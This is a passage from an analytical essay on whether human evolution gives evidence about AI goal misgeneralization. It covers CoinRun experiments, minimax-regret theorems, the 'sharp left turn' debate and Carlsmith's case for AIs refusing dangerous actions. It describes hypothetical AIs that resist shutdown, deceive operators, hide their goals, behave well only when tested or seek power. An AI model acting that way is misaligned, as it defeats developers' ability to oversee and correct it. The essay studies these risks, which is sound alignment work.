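The last requirement is easy to forget. The hospital may have frayed cables and also a circuit breaker that cuts the power in time.

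### From rats to people

Medical researchers face the same task when they use animals to learn about people. The philosopher Daniel Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries* describes how they do it. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on stored crops. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice, and nobody can ethically feed it to people to find out whether they respond like rats or like mice.

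Steel calls the solution comparative process tracing. Researchers work out, stage by stage, how the cause produces its effect in the animal. They then compare the animal with people only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. Trott describes the aflatoxin case in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book. Rats, mice and people all begin to break the poison down in much the same way. Mice then neutralize the dangerous product very effectively, while rats and people don't. In rats the product attaches to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells grown in the laboratory. On this evidence, people process the poison more like rats than like mice.

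Mice share the dangerous first stage with rats but don't get the cancer, because a later stage blocks it. Steel calls such an obstacle a disrupting factor. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009) sets out the rule Steel derives, which is that if every route from the cause pushes towards the effect in rats, then the cause also promotes the effect in people, provided that at least some people have such a route intact. The rule gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The equivalent result for AI would be that some feature makes divergence more likely in at least some training runs, which is a much weaker claim than that most runs end in divergence.

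Even that much can be hard to establish. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, describe drugs that doctors gave to heart attack patients to suppress extra heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that this would reduce sudden deaths. In a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking either of two such drugs died of heart rhythm failures within about ten months, against 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs had set off a second, unsuspected mechanism. Explanations of human desires are less certain than those of heart physiology. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect biologists to be missing at least one vital cause of the values that people evolved.

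Steel also answered an objection he named the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism works the same way in people as in rats, researchers apparently need to know already how it works in people, which would make the rats unnecessary. He replied that a few well-chosen comparisons are enough. Researchers can experiment freely on today's AI systems, so they hardly need the human case as a stand-in for these. But nobody can yet experiment on an AI far more capable than people, and humans and present-day models are both imperfect stand-ins for one.

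### Turner's demand and the reply

In a 2023 forum post, Soares predicted that AIs would come to care about odd correlates of their training signal, much as humans ended up liking ice cream frozen but not melted. A commenter objected that evolution builds only the learning process that produces minds, not the minds themselves. Another commenter called this a nitpick, because humans still show that selecting for something needn't produce a creature that wants it. Turner replied that the objection mattered a great deal, because lessons carry over from evolution to AI only if the two share enough causal structure. Without that, he argued, people are just trading examples that someone has decided to call optimization.

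The commenter he was answering replied that the argument never relied on a common label. In the commenter's view, the evolution example was useful because it drew attention to features of AI training that make misalignment more likely. Once people have noticed those features, they can forget about evolution and think directly about AI.

Turner's position and the reply are closer than they sound. Turner wants proof that AI training has the relevant feature, and the reply gives up on getting that proof from human history. It uses the human case as a source of hypotheses, which is respectable, but only facts about AI can then test them. The comparison with evolution also draws attention to worrying features that evolution shares with AI training, such as scoring results and ignoring motives, and away from things evolution lacked, such as training on human writing and developers who run tests.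 Someone who gets all their hypotheses from evolution will therefore end up with a lopsided list.

### Many goals that fit the same training

The most general candidate for the shared feature is underdetermination, meaning that many different inner goals produce the same behaviour during training. On the savanna, a person who craved ripe fruit and a person who calculated which food would help them leave the most descendants would usually have picked the same fruit. Selection acted on the results, so desires that tended to serve fitness could survive alongside a desire for fitness or in place of one.

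AI training has this feature. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions for an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal. Its training must be varied enough to teach it robust skills, and some stand-in for the intended goal must correlate with that goal during training but not later. The paper describes both conditions as weak, since almost any real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many stand-ins. Its example of a stand-in is people's concern with food and love.

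Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, the video game in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting a coin. A program generates the levels, so each one can be different. The agent starts at the left, sees only the pixels on the screen, and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agent was then tested, without further training, on levels with the coin in random places. It still dodged and jumped as well as before, so its skills had carried over to the new levels even though its goal had not.

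The agent still picked up many coins because they lay in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. That agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the small difference may come simply from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Run to the end" could mean several things, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 trials where it reached the wall, so it was apparently pursuing "move right" rather than "reach the wall". But the agent's critic, a component that estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall. The critic and the component that chose the agent's actions had learned different stand-ins from the same rewards.

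In another test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the reward had favoured colour over shape.

When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the CoinRun agent pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere in the level. But an agent trained to find cheese near one corner of a maze kept relying on the location until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

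The comparison between the CoinRun agent and people has limits. Langosco and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained system itself searches for ways to reach a goal, so the agent may have had only good reflexes. A similar outcome also does not prove a similar cause. Russo raises this problem for Steel's method in general, because several mechanisms can produce the same statistics. People may care about food and love for reasons that have no counterpart in CoinRun.

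### A theorem about rare situations

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, showed mathematically why a few unusual levels matter so much. Their example is a mouse that should find the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the stand-in goal ("go to the corner") perfectly and still score more than some amount C below the best possible on the true goal. Scores run from 0 to 1. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in later use. Real training never finds the perfect agent, so they assume it may stop at any agent whose average score is within ε of the best.

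Their first theorem is that if α is no greater than ε, training may end with an agent that pursues the stand-in and falls short by more than β × C in later use. Suppose 1% of training levels have the cheese somewhere unusual, and training tolerates a shortfall of 2%. An agent that always goes to the corner falls short by at most 1%, so it passes. If 90% of later levels are distinguishing and C is 0.8, the agent can fall short by more than 0.72 out of a possible 1 in later use.

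The second theorem covers a different way of training, in which a second program looks for levels with the highest regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. A mouse that ignored the cheese would soon face only mazes with the cheese far from the corner. Its regret there would exceed 0.8, far above the tolerance of 0.02, so training could not stop at that agent. Any agent that passes this training stays within 0.02 of the best score however the mix of levels changes. In experiments, existing versions of the method were better than ordinary training at preventing agents from learning the stand-in, though not in every case.

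Nothing in human evolution corresponded to the second program by finding the surroundings where a taste for sugar would do the most harm and making our ancestors live there. Developers can do something like this, and it is a serious candidate for a disrupting factor. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues state, it depends on developers being able to produce the distinguishing situations and on the reward being correct in them. Soares doubts that developers can produce the situations that matter most. In his 2023 post he compares testing a powerful AI to making a would-be dictator the pretend ruler of a town, where the townspeople can still beat him up. Passing that test shows little about how he would behave with a real army.

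### The missing premise

The first theorem shows that an agent with the wrong goal can pass training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they study whether this is possible and do not model inductive bias, the tendency of a learning process to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues call their two conditions necessary but insufficient, and write that the outcome depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training method.

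Even if many goals fit the training and only one of them is right, it doesn't follow that the AI will probably have a wrong one. That conclusion also needs a premise about which of the fitting goals the training process favours. In *The Standard Analogy*, even the pessimist Doomimir gives an example of a process that favours the right answer. He expects the shortest program that does clock arithmetic correctly for all numbers up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) to be correct for larger numbers too, although a vast number of other programs agree with it up to a googol and go wrong afterwards.

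To estimate roughly how much the premise matters, suppose a learning process favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that the process produces it. The table gives the chance that the process produces the intended goal rather than one of the rivals that fit the training equally well.

| Rivals that fit the training | Bits needed, compared with the intended goal | Chance that the intended goal wins |
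|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | The same | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 15 more | 97% |
| 1 | 5 fewer | 3% |

The number of goals that fit is not enough to estimate the risk, because even a thousand complicated rivals are almost harmless, while a single rival slightly simpler than the intended goal is nearly certain to win.

The CoinRun results were also consistent when Langosco and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points. If training had picked at random among the goals that fit, some runs should have produced agents that chased the coin. Instead, training had a steady tendency to produce agents that moved right, and researchers can learn to predict such tendencies.

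MIRI's proposal that outer optimization finds minimally viable simple solutions first is the right kind of premise, because it is a claim about inductive bias. But "simple" means different things in the two processes. A change is simple for natural selection if a few mutations produce it, however much computation the brain then has to do. A network can do only a fixed amount of computation. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, performs at most about 500 operations in a row for each word or piece of a word that it writes. They guess that such a model is largely an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns. A desire that came easily to selection might therefore be hard for gradient descent to produce, and vice versa. People's lack of a desire for fitness is some evidence about what came easily to selection, but much weaker evidence about whether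 helpfulness comes easily to a language model.

The other four candidates can be seen as explaining what underdetermination does not. Slow feedback, missing concepts and a small genome are possible reasons why a stand-in would develop instead of the intended goal. A changed environment explains why the difference between the two would start to matter.

### Slow feedback

A person who learned only from how many grandchildren they had would get feedback once, decades too late to use it, whereas hunger gives feedback several times a day. Brains that were rewarded directly by eating, warmth and company could learn far faster, so people came to want those things for their own sake. This explanation is plausible and has some support from computer experiments. Langosco and colleagues cite work by Singh and others showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better on the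 real objective when they learn from a stand-in reward.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything, so an agent that learns only from the score hardly learns. Agents got further when researchers also rewarded them for encountering things they couldn't predict, a crude form of curiosity. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with keys and chests, where only opening a chest earned a reward and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was most of the work. When they changed the maze to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless.

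Whether anything cancels the effect depends on the stage of training. Language models first learn to predict text, and each prediction is scored at once, so there is hardly any delay to favor a stand-in. The delay returns when developers train a model on long tasks and score only the final result. They can also score the intermediate steps, but those scores may be poor guides to the result. For example, an agent rewarded for curiosity might watch random static because it is never predictable. The agent would be pursuing exactly what its training rewarded, and the developers would have written the wrong training objective.

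### Goals that no ancestor could represent

*Evolution Solved Alignment* quotes Soares, who points out that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and that they could not reason explicitly about inclusive genetic fitness. On this account, selection had no more chance of giving them a desire for fitness than of giving one to squirrels that bury nuts.

The CoinRun agent was in a similar position, since it had learned nothing about coins except what it saw in the game. But modern language models have read enormous amounts of human writing before developers begin to reward them for being honest or helpful. They already have concepts of honesty and helpfulness, and training may be able to attach their goals to those concepts. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, has called this a notable difference from natural selection.

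The concept of fitness arrived after human desires were already in place, and selection has had only two or three generations to act since then. This limits what people who stress the human case can conclude from biologists having understood fitness for decades without coming to want it. *Scheming AIs* (2023) removes this limit with a thought experiment in which technology stays at its present level while selection acts on humans for vastly longer. The people who come to dominate might value the spread of their genes in itself, or something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. Or they might have quite different long-term aims and spread their genes to gain power for those aims. The comparison with trained AI would be closer still if selection had acted from the beginning directly on whole brains that could already represent all of these goals.

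Nobody has seen evolution act on organisms that already understood genetic fitness, so the human case is weak evidence about training a system that already understands its objective. Our ancestors' lack of a concept of fitness probably helped cause human goals to diverge from it, but this cause does not apply to present language models.

Such models may still not adopt the intended goal. A model that has the concept of honesty also has the concept of seeming honest to a reviewer, and acting on either would earn good marks most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that nobody needs to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say, and that a model can likewise predict friendly behaviour without being friendly. Having the right concept removes one obstacle to learning the intended goal, but models also have the concepts needed to learn some rival goals.

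### A changed environment

Sweeteners and contraception, the usual examples of human goals diverging from fitness, both depend on new conditions. But if leogao is right that the old drives merely have new consequences, the new conditions did not create the divergence. Similarly, in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model, the agent that goes to the corner does not change when the cheese moves. So a changed environment can't be the whole mechanism, because something else must have produced the stand-in goal first.

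AI systems do meet new conditions after training. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Sotala is reassured that developers, unlike selection, can keep their criterion fixed. A fixed criterion helps but isn't enough. In CoinRun, the coin was worth 10 points throughout, and the agent still ran past it. Training situations also have to vary enough that getting the coin and reaching the end of the level are rewarded differently.

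A goal can go wrong even in familiar surroundings if scoring stops at some point. In David Ackley and Michael Littman's simulation of evolution, agents could hide from predators in trees. The agents evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave, because selection no longer acted on their behavior. Similarly, an AI developer who scores a task only until the model hands in its work leaves the model's later behavior unscored.

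Continued training might cancel this effect. Genes change too slowly to adapt people to supermarkets, but developers can add new situations to the training and update a model within months. Some methods may not need new rewards. In the follow-up CoinRun study, a second agent trained with a method called ACE kept learning in the test levels without any information about reward there. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. Such corrections work only if the agent's behaviour in the new conditions can still be changed.

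### A small genome that has to build a whole brain

The last candidate concerns how much information selection could pass on. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times the size of the human genome. Yudkowsky and Soares add that natural selection could learn only a handful of bits in each generation, while gradient descent calculates an adjustment to every weight for each batch of text.

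Natural selection and gradient descent are more alike in the direction of their steps than in what they change. Suppose a list of numbers θ describes a genome, and F(θ) is its fitness. A mutation adds a small random change δ to θ, equally likely to point in any direction, with variance σ² along each one. Let the chance that the mutation spreads be p + k(∇F·δ), which is a little higher when the mutation raises fitness. The average change per mutation is then the average of δ × (p + k(∇F·δ)). The part with p averages to zero because δ does, leaving kσ²∇F. On average, selection takes a small step in the direction that raises fitness fastest, much as gradient descent takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

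This simple model leaves out sex, the splitting of species, and an environment that changes as the population changes. It also hides the difference that matters here, which is that a network's θ is the finished system, while an animal's θ is only the instructions for growing one.

If the small genome is the main reason why people don't want fitness, the argument fails at the third requirement, since gradient descent has no such bottleneck. The human case would then be a reason to expect less divergence in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a more pessimistic conclusion because they focus on another product of the bottleneck, human kindness. Our ancestors had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe, and making them care about honesty was the shortcut that fit into a small genome. Gradient descent has room to do without this shortcut, so it can teach a model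 to behave honestly when honesty earns reward without making it care about honesty.

Simplicia, the optimist in Davis's dialogue, thinks human desires are such a jumble because selection's sparse feedback left the details to accidents of the ancestral environment. AI training gives much denser feedback, which she thinks leaves few solutions that fit. A language model has to match billions of examples of what to write next, and she guesses that the simplest function that does so just predicts text and has no hidden agenda. Reinforcement learning comes later and often includes a penalty for drifting far from what the model would have written before. She thinks a little steering of this kind is much safer than searching for whatever makes people press a reward button.

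Doomimir replies that of course such models seem to work well, because their training selected them for seeming good to people. He supposes that a good outcome might require 100 bits of precision in an AI's goals, a target that takes up about one part in 10^30 of the possibilities. He thinks present methods might supply a few of those bits. But 100 bits would fit into 13 bytes, a tiny amount compared with the information in billions of examples. So the two sides disagree about whether the examples contain the right 100 bits, not about the size of the target. Those bits would have to include what the AI should do in situations that no example covers.

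The extra room can help or harm, depending on the quality of the feedback. Suppose reviewers miss a lie and approve one dishonest answer in a hundred. A learner with little room might settle for "be honest", which fits the feedback 99 times out of 100. A learner with plenty of room could learn to be honest except on the subjects where reviewers get fooled. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the second learner would learn honesty more exactly than the first. Researchers can test this by planting known mistakes in the feedback and checking whether larger networks copy or ignore them.

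## From different goals to dangerous ones: timing and severity

An AI whose goals differ from its training objective may still be harmless. A tutoring program that has picked up a liking for long examples has diverged from what its developers rewarded, and its pupils will survive. The risk from divergence is a product of two probabilities:

P(serious harm through divergence) = P(divergence) × P(serious harm, given divergence)

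Someone who puts the first factor at 70% and the second at 2% gets a risk of 1.4%. With a second factor of 50%, the risk is 35%. So even if two people agree on how often divergence happens, their risk estimates can still differ by a factor of 25.

The human case is mainly evidence about the first factor. If fitness was the training objective, people's other desires show that selection produced goals that differ from it, but there were no developers for those goals to harm. Measured by population, as Cannell does, the outcome was even a great success.

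Some writers nevertheless try to get the second factor from human history. One attempt concerns timing, because developers will notice divergence too late to correct it if it shows only once an AI is powerful. The other concerns severity, or how bad the world would be if a powerful AI only partly shared human values.

### The sharp left turn

In item 15 of his list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that human behaviour still served fitness long after intelligence became general, even when farming began, which he places about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. This changed later, when new technology, including contraception, arrived very quickly by the standards of natural selection. People also began to reflect on themselves more and to absorb more from their culture, so many of the conditions that had tied their behaviour to fitness failed at about the same time. If AI follows this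 course, a long record of good behaviour will give little assurance that it will continue, and developers will face several failures at once.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects some team eventually to train an AI that works well far outside its training conditions. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its greatest feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He expects that its good behaviour won't carry over to new conditions as its abilities do, and he named this moment the "sharp left turn".

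He imagines a company that trains AIs in video games. They learn to pursue objectives that their operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and not to strip-mine in Minecraft. They also answer moral questions correctly, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one of the AIs becomes far more capable. It keeps the habits that helped it judge situations accurately, but begins to resist shutdown and to deceive its operators when that is useful.

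Soares's explanation resembles Yudkowsky's idea of a simple common core. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, but nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards what its developers want. He adds that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to keep itself running, so greater ability works against a trained willingness to shut down. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of the idea, stresses a point many readers missed, that Soares is making a claim about these dynamics and not just observing that abilities have so far carried over better than goals.

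Soares thinks most of the advance evidence for his view is already in, and he admits the inconvenient result that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. An AI's good scores on moral questions would not reassure him. He points out that chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but a much cleverer chimp would be no more likely than a much cleverer squirrel to give up hunger and eat only for the sake of fitness. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. But he can't say in advance which thresholds, so his claim is hard to test before the event it predicts.

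### Culture as the cause of the leap

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes reach the next generation. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Once people could teach one another, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived. On this account, the leap came from passing on more of what brains learned, not from a sudden large improvement in brains. An AI company puts most of its computing power into one large training run and keeps the result, so it has no similar loss to reduce.

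Pope concluded that anyone who understands this mechanism and sees that it does not apply to AI has no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. He compared evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing from its record, because they would never use landmines.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope had allowed that AI progress might speed up suddenly if AIs began to do AI research or gather their own training data. Mowshowitz thinks these activities closely match people working out how to teach others and preparing lessons for their children, which Pope says caused the human leap. An AI that could do a researcher's job, at machine speed and in many copies, might make progress orders of magnitude faster. This is a good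 reply because AI companies now use their models for a growing share of their own research, so the absence of a cultural leap within a single training run is now only weak evidence against a sudden speed-up.

Mowshowitz also asks us to imagine that civilization had taken millions of years to develop, with slow and steady gains, and that people had consciously pursued genetic fitness throughout. He argues that it would be strange to have exactly the same expectations of AI if we had seen that history instead of ours, so our history must be evidence about AI.

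The test works for someone who has no explanation of the human leap, but Pope claims to have one. A burnt cake normally counts against the recipe, but not if the cook knows the oven was stuck at 300°C. How much the human leap should influence forecasts about AI therefore depends on how sure we are that Pope's explanation is right and complete. There is some doubt about this, because young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, so learning passed between generations long before there were people, and nobody knows exactly what made human culture take off. Mowshowitz's test also changes two things at once, the speed of progress and what people wanted. If people had wanted fitness, that would be evidence about whether goals diverge, but not about when.

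His remarks on culture and selection are more relevant to timing. Natural selection did limit cultures that were bad for reproduction, such as celibate religious orders, which stayed small. But selection did this better when culture changed more slowly. Developers could have the same trouble supervising an AI that starts to change faster than they can check it.

### Ev's 100,000-year absence

Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. He instead tells a story in which Ev, a minor goddess, designed humans 100,000 years ago to spread their genes. She gave them brains that learn, a liking for sweetness and an aversion to pain, tested some groups in Africa, adjusted the design and left. When she returns in 2025, people take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and play video games indoors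 to satisfy their instinct to explore.

Ev is more like an AI company than natural selection is, because she deliberately chose the drives and left the rest to learning. Her tests failed to warn her because people later invented things that her test groups had never seen. The change in conditions came from people themselves, not from an ice age or a new predator. An AI that makes discoveries could likewise create unfamiliar situations for itself, which no developer could have included in a test beforehand.

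Ev was also away the whole time, whereas developers can watch their AI. Byrnes reports an argument that this should make good goals carry over further than abilities. People usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still object to one, so people can teach an AI preferences about things that nobody can yet do. A pessimist would ask whether the AI had really acquired the preference or only something that looked like it under supervision. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic, partly because an AI running a company would have to keep working things out in areas where nobody had tested it.

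The story improves the comparison but adds no evidence. Everything that surprises Ev comes from the same human history that Yudkowsky uses.

### When the break happened

Sotala doubts that there was a late break, since foragers limited their families by infanticide long before modern contraception. Among the Tapirapé of central Brazil, for example, custom allowed three children per family. His post about breeding moths, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, adds that farming peoples developed taboos against infanticide. In his view, contraception let their descendants have small families again without breaking those taboos.

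The writer Gwern replied in the comments that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception. Pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy, and a woman who kills or abandons a newborn has already taken that risk and used that energy. Gwern says this is why contraception has huge effects wherever it arrives. This is a fair point about behaviour, and it supports Yudkowsky's belief that something important changed late, but it doesn't show that what people wanted changed late. A forager who left a fourth child in the jungle was already putting other things ahead of having more children, although leaving the child may sometimes have helped the first three survive.

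The commenter leogao explains how behaviour can change abruptly while goals stay the same. Some drives, like the one behind blinking, prescribe an exact behaviour, while others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and an outside observer would have seen no sign that anyone wanted to. Then people learned how diseases spread, and smallpox soon disappeared. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have easily understood the effort to eradicate smallpox and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. He thinks we would generally be happy with the result if an AI's goals carried over to new conditions that well.

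If the goals differed from the start and only the consequences came late, an early check could have found the difference. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, remarks that anyone who deliberately looked for problems could have shown quite clearly that people in the ancestral environment did not value reproductive fitness for its own sake. For example, a tester could have made a forager the offer Soares describes, to die and be replaced by something that would spread the forager's genes perfectly. No one tested ancestral humans this way, but developers can put such questions to an AI. The method fails if the AI hides its goals, which ancestral humans had no reason to do but which Carlsmith considers a serious danger with AI.

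The possibility reading supports a modest version of the timing claim. A system can serve its training objective well for most of its growth and then stop, so a good record doesn't prove to developers that it will continue. The likelihood reading adds very little, because humans are the only case. Their technology, population, culture and self-reflection all grew together, and we can't tell which of these mattered or whether another intelligent species would have stopped serving evolution's objective earlier.

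Only the mechanism reading could show that a late break is probable in AI, and it would have to rely on Soares's claim that training pulls abilities, but not goals, towards a common structure. Researchers can study that claim by making AI systems more capable and checking which trained behaviours survive, and the result doesn't depend on when humans invented contraception.

### How bad partial agreement would be

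Soares separates three claims. The first is that people do not literally try to maximize their fitness. The second is that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human goals include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The third is that niceness is not inevitable, so AIs will not by default leave humanity a significant share of the universe in a spirit of cooperation.

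Soares supports the second claim with an argument about extremes. Two measures can give similar rankings in most ordinary cases and still differ on which case is best. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person alive is not the best player. A rough concern for goodness may be enough when an AI has little power and chooses among ordinary options, but Soares expects any mismatch to grow in an AI with enormous power, which could choose extreme ones. He also expects such an AI to be as unmoved by our complaints as we would be if natural selection complained about contraception.

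How much this matters depends on the form of the AI's goals as well as their content. Suppose an AI gives human welfare a weight w and some other aim a weight 1 − w, and has to divide its resources between them. If each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, the AI puts everything into the aim with the greater weight, so people get nothing even when w is 49%. If value instead grows with the logarithm of resources, each extra unit is worth less than the last, and the AI chooses the share x for people that maximizes w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x). The maximum is at w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), which gives x = w. People then get 49% of the resources when w is 49%, and even when w is 1% they get a hundredth of a total that might be vast.

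People's concern for having children looks more logarithmic, since many people badly want one or two and hardly anyone wants a thousand. This may be why a partial attachment to reproduction has kept the species going. Nobody knows which form an AI's goals would take. Even a generous share of resources for people would do little good if the AI had a distorted idea of human welfare.

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard would produce a nearly worthless world. But he has not seen anyone make the case for this rigorously. The usual arguments also seem to imply that small differences between two people's values would be just as disastrous if either had enough power.

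A hopeful reply to Soares's third claim is that an AI will live among others who treat it better if they can trust it, and that similar pressures made people fair and honest. Soares calls this wishful thinking because he thinks it misunderstands where human niceness came from. The human case supports him only weakly here, since the one general intelligence that evolution produced does care somewhat about strangers.

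### Refusing dangerous actions

Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he published his essay in November 2025, thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* focuses on the wrong property. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people would value the world an AI would most like, while Carlsmith asks whether the AI will turn down opportunities to seize power, deceive its operators or resist shutdown. An AI that reliably turned them down would be safe even if the world it most wanted were worthless to us.

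The refusals Carlsmith has in mind apply to actions rather than outcomes. An AI that refuses to lie would tell the truth now even if it foresaw that this would lead it to tell five lies later, whereas an AI trying to minimize the number of lies in the world might lie now to prevent those five. He wants AIs to follow instructions in the same way as the first AI, by rejecting any action that would break them now instead of trying to maximize obedience over time.

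The book argues that an AI with many strange desires will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and will therefore always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that wanting more power is not enough to make an AI try to take over, because it would also weigh its aversion to the methods, the consequences of failing and how well it could do by cooperating. The book's conclusion follows easily only if the AI has almost no reason not to try. For AIs of middling ability, which he hopes will help with safety research, developers can strengthen the reasons against trying by restricting what the AIs are able to do.

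Carlsmith also thinks refusals can survive small errors better than long-term goals can. Image classifiers often recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs, even though they make some mistakes that no person would. Producing the most catlike image would be a harder test of whether they have the right concept. Refusing dangerous actions is more like recognizing cats than producing that image. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI might behave oddly in strange cases, but it doesn't follow that it would try to take over the world. He says he has seen some underdeveloped arguments that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to disaster, but none that slightly wrong refusals do.

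Carlsmith grants several worries:

- Companies will want AIs that pursue results over years, such as making money, and such AIs will have some reason to seek power.
- An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take over without lying. Writers on AI risk call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour.
- A refusal can have too little weight, so that a large enough prize outweighs it, or so much that the AI becomes useless for fear of breaking a rule.
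- An AI might build a second AI that lacks its scruples.
- An AI might behave well only because it knows that people are testing it.

Strange motives make all this harder to predict, and developers must get the step from safe tests to real opportunities right the first time. He calls relying on such AIs "extremely dangerous" and wants to use them to find a better method before anyone builds a superintelligence.

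One commenter on the essay doubts that refusals will go deep enough. The commenter argues that people often follow moral rules because they find it rewarding to think of themselves as good, whereas AI training will mostly reward results. A refusal might then be superficial, with the system still searching for ways to get those results.

Carlsmith observes that condoms show how new technology can reveal a difference between what two parties would most like, and that this is not a reason to expect refusals to fail. So the human case, as Soares uses it, is not an objection to Carlsmith's proposal. Human history does, however, include refusals of this kind. If Sotala is right about farming peoples, many of them obeyed a taboo against killing infants, then had small families anyway once contraception let them do so without breaking it. This looks very like the problem of the nearest unblocked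 neighbour. The example is also encouraging, because parents who use contraception have not generally become willing to kill infants.

As an existence proof, the human case can show that people may keep refusing something and still reach the forbidden result by another route. It can't show that divergence seriously harms whoever set the objective, because nobody set evolution's objective. Soares's argument about extremes is a claim about a mechanism, but it doesn't depend on human evolution, and basketball illustrates it equally well.

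To use the likelihood reading, we would have to classify the one known outcome as good or bad, and there is no agreed standard for that. Byrnes asks whether Ev would be pleased or horrified if people replaced their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute. He calls such questions "very stupid", because Ev is fictional and the storyteller can give her any wishes. The people who train an AI, by contrast, have real wishes and can check its behavior against them.

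## How far the case should move an estimate of risk

Anyone who already has an estimate of the danger from AI can use a likelihood ratio to work out how far the human case should move it. The ratio is the probability that people would end up with goals other than fitness if aligning AI is hard, divided by the probability that they would if aligning AI is manageable. Everyone has the same evidence about humans, so people who disagree about the size of the update disagree about these two probabilities, and mostly about the second.

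### A worked calculation

Let "aligning AI is hard" mean that developers who make a serious effort will still usually get an AI whose goals differ from the ones they intended. Suppose a reader thinks this 30% likely before considering human evolution. The reader assigns a probability of 0.95 to human goals diverging from what evolution selected for if aligning AI is hard, and 0.6 if it is manageable. The first figure is below 1 because AI might be hard to align for reasons that never applied to animals, such as an AI's ability to work out what its trainers want to see.

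The reader multiplies the prior probability of each view by the chance of what happened if that view is true. This gives 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for the hard view and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for its rival. The hard view's share of the total is 0.285/0.705, so its probability rises from 30% to about 40%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6.

The risk itself rises by less. If the reader puts the probability of serious harm at 50% when aligning AI is hard and 2% when it is manageable, the overall risk rises from about 16% to 21%.

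The figure of 0.6 is an average over people who are optimistic for different reasons. Some think that training generally passes its objective on to whatever it trains. Human divergence ought to surprise them, so they might have given it a probability of 0.25. Others think that training often goes wrong when nobody intervenes, but that developers can notice and correct it. Natural selection made no effort to prevent divergence, which is why Christiano prefers the comparison with animal breeding, so these optimists expected people to diverge just as confidently as the pessimists did. If the reader's 70% is split equally between the two kinds of optimism, the update looks like this:

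| View | Before | Chance it gave to human divergence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
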